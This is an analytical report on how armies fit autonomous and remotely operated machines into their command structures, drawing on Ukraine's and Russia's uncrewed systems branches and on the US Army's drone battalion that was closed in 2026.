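# How Armed Forces Organise Autonomous Machines: Units, Command Chains and Human-Machine Teams

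## How armed forces are organised, and what machines change

Armed forces have used machines without crews for decades, and a few of the early ones could pick their own targets. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radars. That arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the change has largely been in how many such machines are used. Ukrainian forces carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), the retired Australian general Mick Ryan reports that President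 Volodymyr Zelenskyy ordered the supply of 50,000 ground robots in April.

When an armed force has many autonomous machines, someone has to own them, repair them, find operators for them, assign their tasks and answer for what goes wrong. Armies already do the equivalent for people through a structure that developed over centuries, and the machines have to fit into that structure or change it.

### Units, echelons and loans

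Armies group soldiers into nested units. In the US Army, about nine soldiers make a squad, and three or four squads make a platoon of 30 to 40 under a lieutenant. Several platoons make a company, several companies make a battalion of several hundred, and several battalions make a brigade of a few thousand. Divisions and corps are above the brigade. Most other armies use the same structure with local variations. Each level is called an echelon, and commanders at higher echelons are supposed to look further ahead. A platoon leader thinks about the next few hours, while a corps commander thinks about the next days or weeks. Navies and air forces nest their units in the same way but use other names, such as squadrons, wings and fleets.

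Some elements of a unit are organic, meaning they belong to it permanently and train with it all year, while others are on loan. A brigade may lend an engineer company to one of its battalions for a river crossing and take it back the next day. Loans differ in how much authority the borrowing commander gets. Under "operational control", for instance, that commander may give the unit its tasks, while the parent unit remains responsible for matters such as discipline, administration and training.

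The US Army's first robot platoon, which an experimental infantry company set up from September 2023, shows both arrangements. During a 2024 exercise in California, the platoon went on loan, under operational control, to a cavalry squadron and then to a parachute battalion (Young and Winstead, *Human-Machine Integration*, 2025). Its leader took directions from the battalion commander or a company commander, depending on whom the platoon was supporting, and passed them to an air section and a ground section. Young and Winstead propose making such a platoon a permanent specialist element of an infantry battalion. They would also allow the battalion to split it and attach the parts to different companies, though they think this works less well because the platoon leader can then no longer coordinate the air and ground robots.

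### Command, control and the staff

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) separates command from control. Command is the authority that a person lawfully holds over subordinates by rank or assignment, and "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters." Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out what the commander wants, through orders, reports, boundaries on a map and radio networks. Computers already do a good deal of control, but none holds command in the Army's sense, because no law gives a computer rank or makes anyone its subordinate.

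A commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and this rule matters a great deal once armed forces use machines. When a colonel lets a captain decide when to attack, both are accountable for the decision. The captain answers to the colonel for how he used the authority, and the colonel answers to higher command for what the captain does.

A brigade commander cannot personally read every report or work out how much fuel three battalions need, so a headquarters staff does this. Its officers work in sections such as personnel, intelligence, operations and supply. They sort incoming information, draft plans and orders, and keep neighbouring units informed. They advise the commander and make only the decisions the commander has delegated to them.

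Most Western armies profess mission command, in which the superior states what is to happen and why and leaves the subordinate to work out how. It grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victories. Nineteenth-century armies moved so far and so fast that no general could run the whole battle himself, and the officer on the spot often knew better than the general staff what was going on. NATO's definition refers to "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises this wording for making the idea nearly empty, because even the Russian army, with its rigid central direction, leaves execution to those below. On the stricter reading, only the intent comes from above.

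Suppose a brigade has to keep enemy reserves away from a bridge that a neighbouring force will cross at dawn. The brigade's order states this purpose and assigns one battalion the ridge above the only paved road. The battalion commander divides the ridge among the companies. One company commander sends a platoon to a farm at the eastern end, to be there by four in the morning, so that the company can cover a road junction. The lieutenant leading the platoon therefore knows her own task, the company's purpose (cover the junction) and the battalion's (close the road to the reserves). When she arrives, she sees trucks turning off the road onto a forest track that nobody at brigade had noticed and that nobody can see from the farm. Under detailed orders she would hold the farm, report, and wait, but under mission command she sends a squad to block the track and tells the company, because the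 battalion wanted the farm only as a means of stopping the trucks. This is why the US Army wants every leader to understand the intent two echelons up.

A robot in her place that drove to the farm and watched the junction would have done exactly what its orders required, and it would go on doing so while the trucks passed. To act as the lieutenant did, it would need the purpose in a form it could use, a way to recognise that the task no longer served that purpose, and permission to depart from the task. Permission is the hard part for the army. The US Army tells commanders to fit a subordinate's freedom to the situation, based on factors such as risk, training, trust and how unclear the law and ethics are. Commanders have years of practice judging lieutenants on these points but very little judging software.

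New technology also encourages tighter command. Distance and speed made mission command necessary, but a general who can watch a platoon through a live drone feed may feel that it is no longer needed. Some officers predicted in the 1990s that digital communications would end mission command, and the spread of AI has revived the argument. Smarter machines might loosen command, but they could equally well let headquarters direct every squad.

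### Degrees of autonomy

A machine's autonomy is the share of a task that it performs without a person acting. The most widely used definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which also sets up an approval process for some of these weapons. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the wording below comes from the 2023 text.

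A *remotely operated* platform is actively controlled by a person who is not aboard. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though its software may still find and rank candidate targets, time the shot and steer the munition. An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon classes an *operator-supervised* system as a type of autonomous weapon. It does not need anyone's consent to fire, but it is designed so that a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

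Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous thus depends on who or what chooses the target. A missile that steers itself for the last ten kilometres is semi-autonomous if a person picked its target. The Department of Defense limits "specific target group" to a particular formation of tanks or a particular flight of aircraft, and excludes a general class such as one model of tank. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also includes the word "intended", so a machine that could choose targets by itself may still count as semi-autonomous if its users mean to choose for it.

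Scholars and journalists more often talk about a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon fires unless a person stops it, which is close to the operator-supervised category. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody is in a position to stop the weapon.

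One drone can pass through several of these categories in a single flight. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it dives into a target and explodes. In earlier versions, according to Just Security, an operator flew the aircraft for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the selected target even if the data link failed. The Switchblade was therefore remotely operated during the search and semi-autonomous during the dive, because a person had chosen the target and the machine did the rest. If a hypothetical new rule let the software pick another vehicle when the first disappeared behind a building, the drone would become an autonomous weapon as soon as it used that rule, even though its hardware had not changed.

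Orders can change whether a machine counts as autonomous as easily as software can. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said operators make the final call on every engagement, which puts them "in the loop". The enemy's movements can also change the category. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one at a time, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. Asking whether a weapon is autonomous is therefore often of little use without specifying the moment and whose orders it is under.

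The categories above concern weapons, and a vehicle may be autonomous in one function but not in another. In November 2026 a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres without intervention on a combat mission. The robot followed a route that people had chosen, and soldiers had first scanned it with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. A robot that Ukraine landed on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July 2026 carried a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026).

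Such cases are unusual. Most uncrewed ground vehicles in Ukraine still depend on a person to steer them, or have only limited autonomy. RAND's April commentary, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), explains that driving across a battlefield is at least as complex as driving through a city. The computing power for it must either be on board, which makes the robot more expensive, or be reached over the same link that autonomy was supposed to replace. Operators therefore use radio, which the enemy can jam, or a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits the range and can break. Autonomy so far mostly covers narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, both retired from the US Army, described a similar situation in an analysis that Military Times summarised in October. Partial autonomy has gone further in the air, though CSIS's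 *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* still describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical when engaging a target.

According to RAND, remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but they keep operators out of the line of fire, so operators survive when the enemy destroys their robots.

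### Teammate or tool

A human-machine team consists of people and machines that share a task and divide the roles between them, though usage varies. The Atlantic Council (2023), a Washington think tank, includes both soldiers working with semi-autonomous vehicles and people working with AI that exists only as software. The US Army prefers the term "human-machine integration" for formations that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles.

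It is disputed whether soldiers and robots can literally form a team. The argument that they can is that members of a team rely on one another's timing and adjust to one another, and this does seem to happen between soldiers and robots. In the experimental platoon's exercises, armed robots were supposed to meet the enemy first, but the plan kept failing because riflemen opened fire before the robots could draw the enemy's attention. In a simulation by the US Army Research Laboratory, which Military Times also reported, 13 soldiers ran a mixed formation of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft for two weeks, and effective patterns of coordination developed. If the soldiers and machines also share a goal, and the machines can keep pursuing it when the radio link drops, the group has much of what people ordinarily mean by a team. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people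 also develop good habits around equipment that nobody counts as a team member, such as a ship's engines.

Sceptics argue that machines lack the commitment and accountability expected of soldiers. The US Army grounds trust between soldiers in competence, character and commitment, and expects it to grow through shared hardship and danger. A robot may be competent, but it has made no commitment, and it shares a goal only in the sense that somebody entered one. John Boyd, the American strategist, described the German version of mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and receives freedom of action in return. A machine cannot be party to such a contract because it can neither accept the obligation nor break it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* adds that a court can convict a commander who errs,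 but not a robot.

Defenders of the word "team" can fairly reply that soldiers often manage with much less trust. When units are thrown together in the middle of a large battle, the U.S. Army expects commanders to assume basic competence in people they have never met, because they share training and doctrine. If that is enough for a team, reliance on a well-tested machine might be too. But soldiers who are strangers are still bound by orders and law, which gives commanders a further reason to trust them. The disagreement is over what makes a team. Some machines already qualify if coordination is enough, but no machine does, however capable it becomes, if members must have obligations to each other.

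Calling a machine a teammate still has practical effects. Contributors to *Ares & Athena*, a British Army think tank's magazine, expect human-machine teams to affect soldiers' trust and emotional attachment, and in time the military's idea of itself. A soldier who regards the machine as a comrade may defer to it, and people under time pressure already tend to follow an algorithm's recommendation without checking it. The word also affects how blame is understood. When a lieutenant commits a wrong, both the lieutenant and the colonel may have to answer for it. If a machine takes the lieutenant's place, only the colonel is left to answer, and he may have had no way of foreseeing what the machine did. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap, which the word "teammate" does not close and may obscure.

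### Four questions

Every armed force that takes in these machines has to settle four questions, whether or not anyone puts them in writing.

An army can gather its autonomous machines in a separate branch, form specialist battalions that lend them out, give each infantry battalion its own robot platoon, or issue them to squads as it does radios. Concentrating the machines builds expertise and makes buying easier, but dispersing them makes them available at short notice to the troops who need them.

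Officers have long used a rule of thumb that one person can direct three to seven subordinates. For robots, researchers estimate the number with a measure called fan-out, which depends on how much attention each robot needs. Rowland and Hester expect soldiers to move from operating one machine to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole autonomous formations by mission command. Most ground robots in Ukraine are still at the first of these stages.

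A single label for a whole machine rarely describes what it may decide. A useful description states how much the machine may decide about each function (the route, the target, when to fire, whether to turn back) and names the person who may change that setting.

Military doctrine holds commanders responsible for what their subordinates do. It was written for subordinates who can also be held responsible themselves, and it leaves open what a commander must have known, and been able to stop, before blame is fair.

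An army cannot settle separately how many machines each soldier directs, how much the machines decide, and who is accountable for those decisions. If a commander wants one soldier to direct twenty machines instead of two, the machines must decide more. The soldier then sees less of each decision, which makes it harder to hold the soldier or their commander accountable for any one of them.

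## Ukraine and Russia: a separate branch for uncrewed systems

Ukraine was the first country to create a separate military branch for uncrewed systems, in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Ordinary brigades in both armies also have drone units, and in Ukraine these hit more targets than the branch does.

### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

Ukrainian drone warfare developed inside front-line units. Pilots taught colleagues in other brigades and dealt directly with manufacturers before their teams had any official status, according to CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*. By 2024 the strongest teams belonged to the Ground Forces, the National Guard and the Security Service, and no single officer commanded all of them.

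Zelenskyy announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in February 2024. He chose Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi as its first commander on 10 June and established the branch by decree on 25 June. At first it did little fighting of its own. According to CSIS, it wrote doctrine for every level from squad to battalion, trained soldiers, helped other units plan operations and kept in touch with 90% of Ukraine's manufacturers of uncrewed systems. It generally had no battalions, apart from a few small groups.

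So Sukharevskyi commanded almost none of Ukraine's best drone units, although his title suggested that he ran its drone war. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unites Unmanned Systems Forces with top 'Drone Line' units*, soldiers who spoke anonymously to the broadcaster Suspilne said that his relations with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, were tense from the start. They also said that the president, not Syrskyi, had picked Sukharevskyi.

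In February 2025 Zelenskyy also launched the Drone Line, a project to expand and coordinate five of the best drone units. The members listed in the Ukrainian Ground Forces' *DRONE LINE* include the 427th "Rarog" regiment, which began as a company, and a unit of border guards. In Euromaidan Press' *Nothing like 2022*, the commander of another member, the K-2 regiment, described the aim as a belt 10 to 15 kilometres deep in which Russian troops could not move without losses, with constant air support for the Ukrainian infantry.

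The two efforts merged in June 2025. Zelenskyy replaced Sukharevskyi with Major Robert Brovdi, whose brigade, Magyar's Birds, was a founding member of the Drone Line. On 20 June the branch announced a new grouping that put all its units and the Drone Line under a single chain of command. By March 2026 the branch had five brigades, nine regiments and twelve separate battalions, some of them for sea drones, according to *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization* (Parfonov, 2026). It was still growing in September, when *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) reported that a new 446th Brigade was already recruiting, shortly after the 445th.

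Orders to a drone crew in this grouping go from the commander-in-chief (now Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrskyi's successor) to Brovdi, then to a brigade or regiment commander, and down through battalion and company. Another crew a few kilometres away may belong to an infantry brigade, and its orders come from the same commander-in-chief through a corps, a brigade and that brigade's drone battalion. The two crews may be watching the same road, but the commander-in-chief is the lowest officer with authority over both, unless one crew's unit has been lent to the other's chain of command.

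The second chain is larger. Colonel Andrii Ostapenko, who heads a new drone directorate in the Ground Forces, said in October that every battalion is to have a drone company, every brigade a drone battalion and every corps a drone regiment, according to Главком's *У складі Сухопутних військ ЗСУ створено Дронові сили*. In March, Parfonov had found only a platoon in each mechanised battalion. According to Syrskyi's figures, which Parfonov also reports, Ukrainian drones struck more than 105,200 targets in February 2026, and the Unmanned Systems Forces accounted for a quarter of them.

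### Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces

Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced the plan for a drone branch in December 2024. On 12 November 2025 its deputy commander, Colonel Sergei Ishtuganov, said it had been established. In an interview quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces*, he said its regiments and battalions were already fighting under a unified plan, in coordination with the other branches.

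According to Defence24's *Putin's last chance*, Russia's branch has a directorate in the General Staff in Moscow, matching offices in the services and military districts, and smaller staff sections in the formations below. (A military district is a regional command that supplies the troops for one part of the front.) The branch's headquarters works out what drones the units need and plans purchases and repairs, but another directorate of the defence ministry signs the contracts. The first commander was a lieutenant colonel. Colonel General Denis Lyamin, previously chief of staff of the Central Military District, took over in August 2026. His Ukrainian counterpart, Brovdi, is still a major. A lieutenant colonel would have had trouble getting people and money from the generals who run Russia's districts, and Lyamin should find that easier.

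Russia planned units for nearly every echelon at once, then enlarged the plan while carrying it out. The table compares the Russian plan with the structure Ostapenko described for Ukraine's Ground Forces. The Russian entries come from Defence24 and Parfonov.

| Level | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Brovdi's grouping of brigades, regiments and battalions | 50th "Varyag" Brigade and the Rubikon centre, the largest drone unit |
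| Military district | no equivalent | a regiment each, with some now becoming brigades |
| Corps (Ukraine), combined-arms army or corps (Russia) | a regiment | a battalion, with some now becoming regiments |
| Division | no equivalent | a company of 120 in the original tables for motor rifle and tank divisions, now battalions in some motor rifle divisions |
| Brigade | a battalion | a battalion, by 2028 |
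| Infantry battalion | a company | a platoon, in the Airborne Forces |

Estimates of the total differ. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* forecasts around 190 battalions, most of them flying aerial drones for the Ground Forces, the Airborne Forces and the Naval Infantry. Parfonov draws on Russian planning documents that call for at least 204 battalions inside brigades, regiments and military bases by 2028, although the final order of battle in the same material lists only 150. The planners probably revised the number more than once or counted attached battalions separately. In November 2026 a deputy defence minister, Viktor Goremykin, said that all of Russia's combined-arms formations now had drone units, according to *Минобороны* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT. His statement does not show whether those units have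 all their crews.

The main public source for the size of Russia's branch is its enemy, Ukraine. *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (Terajima, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Syrskyi, citing Ukrainian intelligence, put the branch at 101,000 people and its target at 165,500 by the end of the year. In March he had given 101,000 as a projection for 1 April, so the later figure may be the same projection rather than a new count. Parfonov puts the finished force at nearly 210,000, including about 16,000 in headquarters. He also reports a plan to recruit 78,800 people by the end of 2026, mostly students, aviation veterans and women, and a shortfall of 77.7 billion roubles (about $900 million) in funding for one phase. Even so, some units were forming ahead of schedule.

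These forces need a lot of people. The planned regiment for a military district has 1,739 servicemembers and 114 drone crews, or about 15 people per crew, including the crew itself, commanders, technicians and other support staff.

Russia's branch also differs from Ukraine's in who commands the units in battle. Brovdi has a combat command of his own, while Lyamin's headquarters seems mainly to equip and train the force and set its standards. Most of the Russian brigades fight under the regional commander whose sector they are in. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), relying on an analysis by Ireneusz Kulesza, a colonel in the Polish reserve, lists eight brigades whose place in the chain of command is known. Five answer to a military district, one answers to the Airborne Forces, and two are in the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief.

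### Drone assault units

Both branches group soldiers by the equipment they use. Ukraine has also been trying single units that contain everything needed for one kind of attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in January 2026 that "drone assault units" would have their own staffing and concept for using drones, according to 24 Канал's *Федоров анонсував створення дроново-штурмових підрозділів*. Kyiv Independent's *'A new model of warfare'* (2026) reported that the ministry formally introduced the units on 15 April as a single system of aerial drones, ground robots and infantry.

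Fedorov's example was Code 9.2, a unit that had fought near Kupiansk in the north-east. It began in 2022 as a foot reconnaissance platoon and added drones by the end of that year. It became a strike company in 2024, an assault battalion in January 2025 and a regiment that August. MilitaryLand's *475th Assault Regiment* lists the regiment's size as 500 to 1,500 people and its commander as Major Oleksandr Nesterenko. When Code 9.2 was still a battalion, one of its commanders said it would assign 70% of its missions to robots, according to Ukrinform's *Andrii ‘Old Man’ Mishchenko, CODE 9.2 Assault Battalion Commander* (2025).

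Conflits' *CODE 9.2, Ukraine's laboratory of contemporary warfare* (2026) describes a unit whose pilots, technicians and electronic-warfare specialists serve inside its assault units. In an ordinary brigade, an infantry company that needs a drone over a tree line may have to ask its battalion, which asks the brigade, which assigns the job to a drone battalion that is also handling other requests. In Code 9.2, the infantry and the pilots are under the same commander, who can change the plan for both at once. If the drones fail to clear the tree line, that commander also decides whether the infantry goes in.

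When Code 9.2 became a regiment, it left its parent brigade and joined the newly established Assault Forces rather than the Unmanned Systems Forces, according to MilitaryLand's *CODE 9.2 Grows from Battalion to Regiment* (2025). The unit that the ministry presented as its model for combining drones with infantry therefore developed entirely outside the drone branch.

The evidence that such units work better is thin. The ministry credited them with freeing a large amount of territory in the south since February, and Syrskyi said that Ukraine had regained nearly 50 square kilometres in March. The announcement did not compare them with ordinary assault units in the same sector, so it does not show whether the gains came from the new organisation, good troops or a weak Russian defence. In July Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov, the model's main sponsor. Fedorov had quarrelled with Syrskyi, who reportedly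 saw drones and robots as a supplement to existing forces, while Fedorov wanted to shift most of the fighting to them, according to 24ur's *Fedorov* (2026). Syrskyi, the model's best-placed sceptic, has since left as well.

### Replacing infantry in the Third Army Corps

The Third Army Corps grew out of the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, and its commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, has the most ambitious plan for ground robots in the Ukrainian army. In May 2026 his adviser said the corps would replace roughly 30% of its infantry with robots by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. In June the deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, said instead that the order was to cut the number of people on the forward edge by 30% by autumn, and that he hoped for 50% later, according to 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30%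 людей на фронті* (2026). By September the goal was around a third of frontline troops by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

These are different targets. A corps can take a third of its soldiers out of the forward trenches and keep the same number of infantrymen, if those soldiers move a few kilometres back and operate robots. Replacing a third of the infantry would mean that the corps needs fewer infantrymen. Zhorin also said that even this corps' brigades were short of people, so robots may take over some posts that nobody was filling.

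The unit NC13 has gone furthest. It started as a platoon in an assault battalion, and until the summer of 2025 its robots mostly carried supplies and evacuated the wounded. Then one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days without infantry. In another operation, robots attacked a position and took prisoners, and infantry occupied it 15 minutes later without firing a shot. Biletskyi ordered the creation of a separate strike unit in September 2025, according to LB.ua's *Вдалося імітувати атаку штурмової групи* (2026).

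NC13 now belongs to the 3rd Assault Brigade and does only strike missions. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that a sister unit, NOVA, runs supply and evacuation for the whole brigade and helps the rest of the corps. Most of NC13's members are former infantrymen, and others come from civilian life or are returning after going absent without leave. Everyone takes a 28-day course, with a test every two or three days and a final exam. Because no robot arrives ready for combat, the unit has its own workshop of engineers, mechanics and welders. It has also written its own control software so that operators can steer machines from different makers in the same way.

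These robots decide very little. Reuters found the operators in a command centre in the Kharkiv region, with controllers in their hands, watching a video feed while they fired a machine gun mounted on a robot. In the terms used earlier, such a robot is remotely operated, and the person who fires the gun answers for the shot much as a soldier with a rifle would. (Attacks without an operator have happened elsewhere in the war.)

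Most reports of the corps' results come from the corps itself. According to Tucha, Ukrainian troops in Operation Vivaldi, its offensive in the autumn of 2026, had retaken 176 square kilometres and captured at least 250 Russian soldiers by early October. NC13 has fitted explosive robots with two disposable grenade launchers, so that one machine can fire at a position, then drive into it and explode. Zinkevych says that Russian soldiers repeatedly mistook this for the start of an infantry assault and left. The robots' share of the gains is hard to isolate because other Ukrainian units also fought in the sector and heavy jamming of Russian drones came first.

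NC13's best-known figure is 6,000 lives saved, which Zinkevych explains is the number of people robots replaced on strike missions. Destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and his unit sends two explosive robots instead. But the same eight soldiers would have gone on many such raids, so the 6,000 are dangerous trips, and the corps can do without far fewer soldiers than that. His estimate that robots did the work of about 3,600 fighters, or seven battalions, in Operation Vivaldi is also much larger than the number of soldiers the corps can do without.

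It is therefore unclear how far the 30% plan has progressed. According to London Loves Business' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines*, the corps has published activity figures, such as more than 15,700 robot missions and about 3,300 tonnes of supplies, and says that uncrewed systems carry out 90% of its frontline evacuations. None of these figures shows how many infantrymen it has taken off the line. UA.News reports that ground robots account for at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, though the corps' 90% covers only its own sector and only the stretch nearest the enemy. Zhorin says that robots now handle supply almost entirely, which suggests that they have gone furthest there.

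Replacing infantry has been harder. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands the robots of another Ukrainian battalion, said in February that explosive ground robots made up "an insignificant fraction" of successful attacks by uncrewed systems (Rozouvan, 2026, *DDAC 2026*). In early November Ukrainian forces sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks this will not matter much, since Ukraine is building tens of thousands more and the next 28 might get through. Even when robots take a position, though, soldiers still have to hold it (Indian Express, *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches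 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

### Is a separate branch worth having?

A branch can train people, set standards and buy equipment for everyone at once. According to Zinkevych, so few units use strike robots because they try them, fail a few times and go back to their old methods. Steering the robot is easier than organising the planning, reconnaissance, preparation and repair around it, and commanders often will not commit people and time to that work. This supports having a branch, which could solve the problem once and pass on the solution. However, NC13 solved it without belonging to the branch, and it trains soldiers from other units too. Training and standards seem to need an expert unit with some spare time, which either a branch or a good brigade can provide.

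Procurement involves a similar trade-off. Central buying gives manufacturers large orders and a single point of contact, and Russia's defence ministry made central supply one of the main purposes of its branch. But drones change quickly, and the people who notice what has stopped working are at the front. NC13 sometimes has the manufacturer's engineers come to its own workshop. When Russia began centralising, Stepanenko (2024), in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*, argued that the ministry mainly wanted control over operators and developers who had some independence, and that the change might worsen Russian drone operations. The Russian branch has since grown enormously, but its growth does not show whether its crews fly better or worse than the informal detachments did.

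The best argument for a separate branch is that it can concentrate skilled crews where they matter most. Larger drone units can cover more of the front and help brigades whose own drone companies are weak, as Long War Journal's *Ukraine bets on unmanned systems with expansion of best drone units* (2025) argued. An infantry brigade's drone battalion stays with its brigade even when its part of the front is quiet. In June 2026 Ukraine massed its best drone units against the supply lines to Crimea, according to Korshak's *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* (2026). That would be hard to arrange if every crew belonged to the brigade holding its part of the front.

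Brovdi says that his grouping caused 13,468 Russian casualties in September 2026 and 20,002 in November, and that the army's Delta system has verified these figures, according to UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff estimated total Russian losses in September at 46,230, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026), so the grouping would have caused about 29% of them. One Ukrainian expert quoted in the same article thinks that drones cause 70 to 80% of Russian casualties. If these figures are right, the grouping caused roughly two-fifths of the drone casualties in September, and crews outside it caused the rest.

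The figures support only the claim that putting these units under one commander did not make them worse. They do not show that the branch improved its crews, because the grouping was formed from units already among the best in the country, which would probably have done well wherever they served. A fair test would compare crews with similar skill and supplies inside and outside the branch, and neither side has published one.

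The case against a separate branch starts from the infantry's needs. A drone crew that belongs to the unit it supports knows the ground and the people, and it isn't sent away when another sector becomes more important. Oleh Romanov, deputy commander of the Third Army Corps' own drone regiment, expected that keeping the regiment inside the corps would speed up decisions and divide responsibility more clearly, according to Ukrinform's *Oleh “Romakha” Romanov, second in command of the unmanned systems regiment*. The "Lava" regiment, whose ground robot made the nearly 20-kilometre drive described earlier, belongs to a National Guard corps and has its own research laboratories. Interfax-Ukraine's *Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* gives a more qualified account of that drive than later reports do. The robot covered 93% of the route by itself, and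 an operator steered it for the other 1.4 kilometres. The regiment eventually wants one dispatcher to look after several robots, so this attempt to widen the span of control comes from a corps' own regiment and not from the branch that exists to develop such methods.

Two chains of command in one sector cause trouble, as the 59th Assault Brigade shows. This infantry brigade moved from the Ground Forces to the Unmanned Systems Forces after the new branch appeared, and it was the only infantry brigade there with its own stretch of the front, in the Pokrovsk sector defended by the 9th Army Corps. The brigade was in effect on loan to the corps, whose commander depended on it to hold the line even though it belonged to another branch. In October, UA.News' *The 59th Assault Brigade will be returned to the Ukrainian Armed Forces* reported that the brigade would go back to the Ground Forces and join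 the corps.

Drone units are easier to lend than infantry because they can leave without opening a gap in the line. The branch does much of its fighting in other people's sectors. In the first five days of October, by Brovdi's figures, 47% of the casualties it inflicted were in the sector of a single National Guard corps. This arrangement works if the corps commander and the drone commander agree on priorities. If they disagree and the corps loses a village, each can blame the other, either for sending the drones elsewhere or for not requesting them in time. The planned US command will face the same problem.

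The chains also compete for recruits. In September the branch was recruiting for its new 446th Brigade. In October the Ground Forces began their own recruiting and training for drone units under the brand name "Drone Forces". Ostapenko insisted that this was not a separate branch and would not duplicate or compete with the Unmanned Systems Forces. He may be right about their tasks, but a young Ukrainian who can fly a drone can join only one of them, and the infantry, which needs people most, has the hardest job to recruit for. Russia has had a similar problem. Stepanenko thought in 2024 that the ministry was breaking up informal drone detachments partly to free their members for other duties.

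## The United States in 2026: a drone battalion closed, a new command planned

The US Army created a specialised drone battalion in Europe in November 2025 and decided to close it less than a year later. Four weeks after members of Congress objected, the defence secretary announced a much larger organisation for autonomous machines that would serve all the US armed forces.

### The Unmanned Assault Battalion

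The battalion belonged to the 173rd Airborne Brigade, a parachute brigade stationed in Europe. Its 600 soldiers were assigned to learn from Ukrainian drone units and pass their tactics to the rest of the US military, according to Military Times. The brigade built its own drones, and the Army intended to send the battalion anywhere that needed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers ask Army to explain*.

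General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, then ordered the battalion to return to being airborne infantry after one last multinational exercise in September. The Army's reason was that drones should spread across all its units. There are good arguments for this. LaNeve's predecessor, General Randy George, who had championed drones, also wanted ordinary soldiers, not only specialists, to have them. And an airborne brigade has just a few infantry battalions, so converting one takes away a large share of its riflemen.

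The closure also followed from what LaNeve called "back to basics", an order to the whole force to concentrate on its primary combat mission. This reason partly conflicts with the first, because every battalion needs time to practise if it is to fly drones, and concentrating on core tasks takes some of that time away.

On 1 September, a bipartisan group of Senators Jeanne Shaheen, Thom Tillis and Angus King and Representative Michael Turner wrote to LaNeve and the departing Army secretary, Dan Driscoll. They argued that war is changing faster than a conventional formation can adapt, and that without a specialised unit the Army would learn less from the Ukrainians. They asked for the data and analysis behind the decision, and asked whether the Army or the Pentagon's leadership had made it.

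They had reason to ask, because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed George in April without explaining why, and Driscoll, George's ally, resigned in the week of the letter. The battalion had lost its protectors, so its closure is hard to treat as purely a judgement about how to organise drones.

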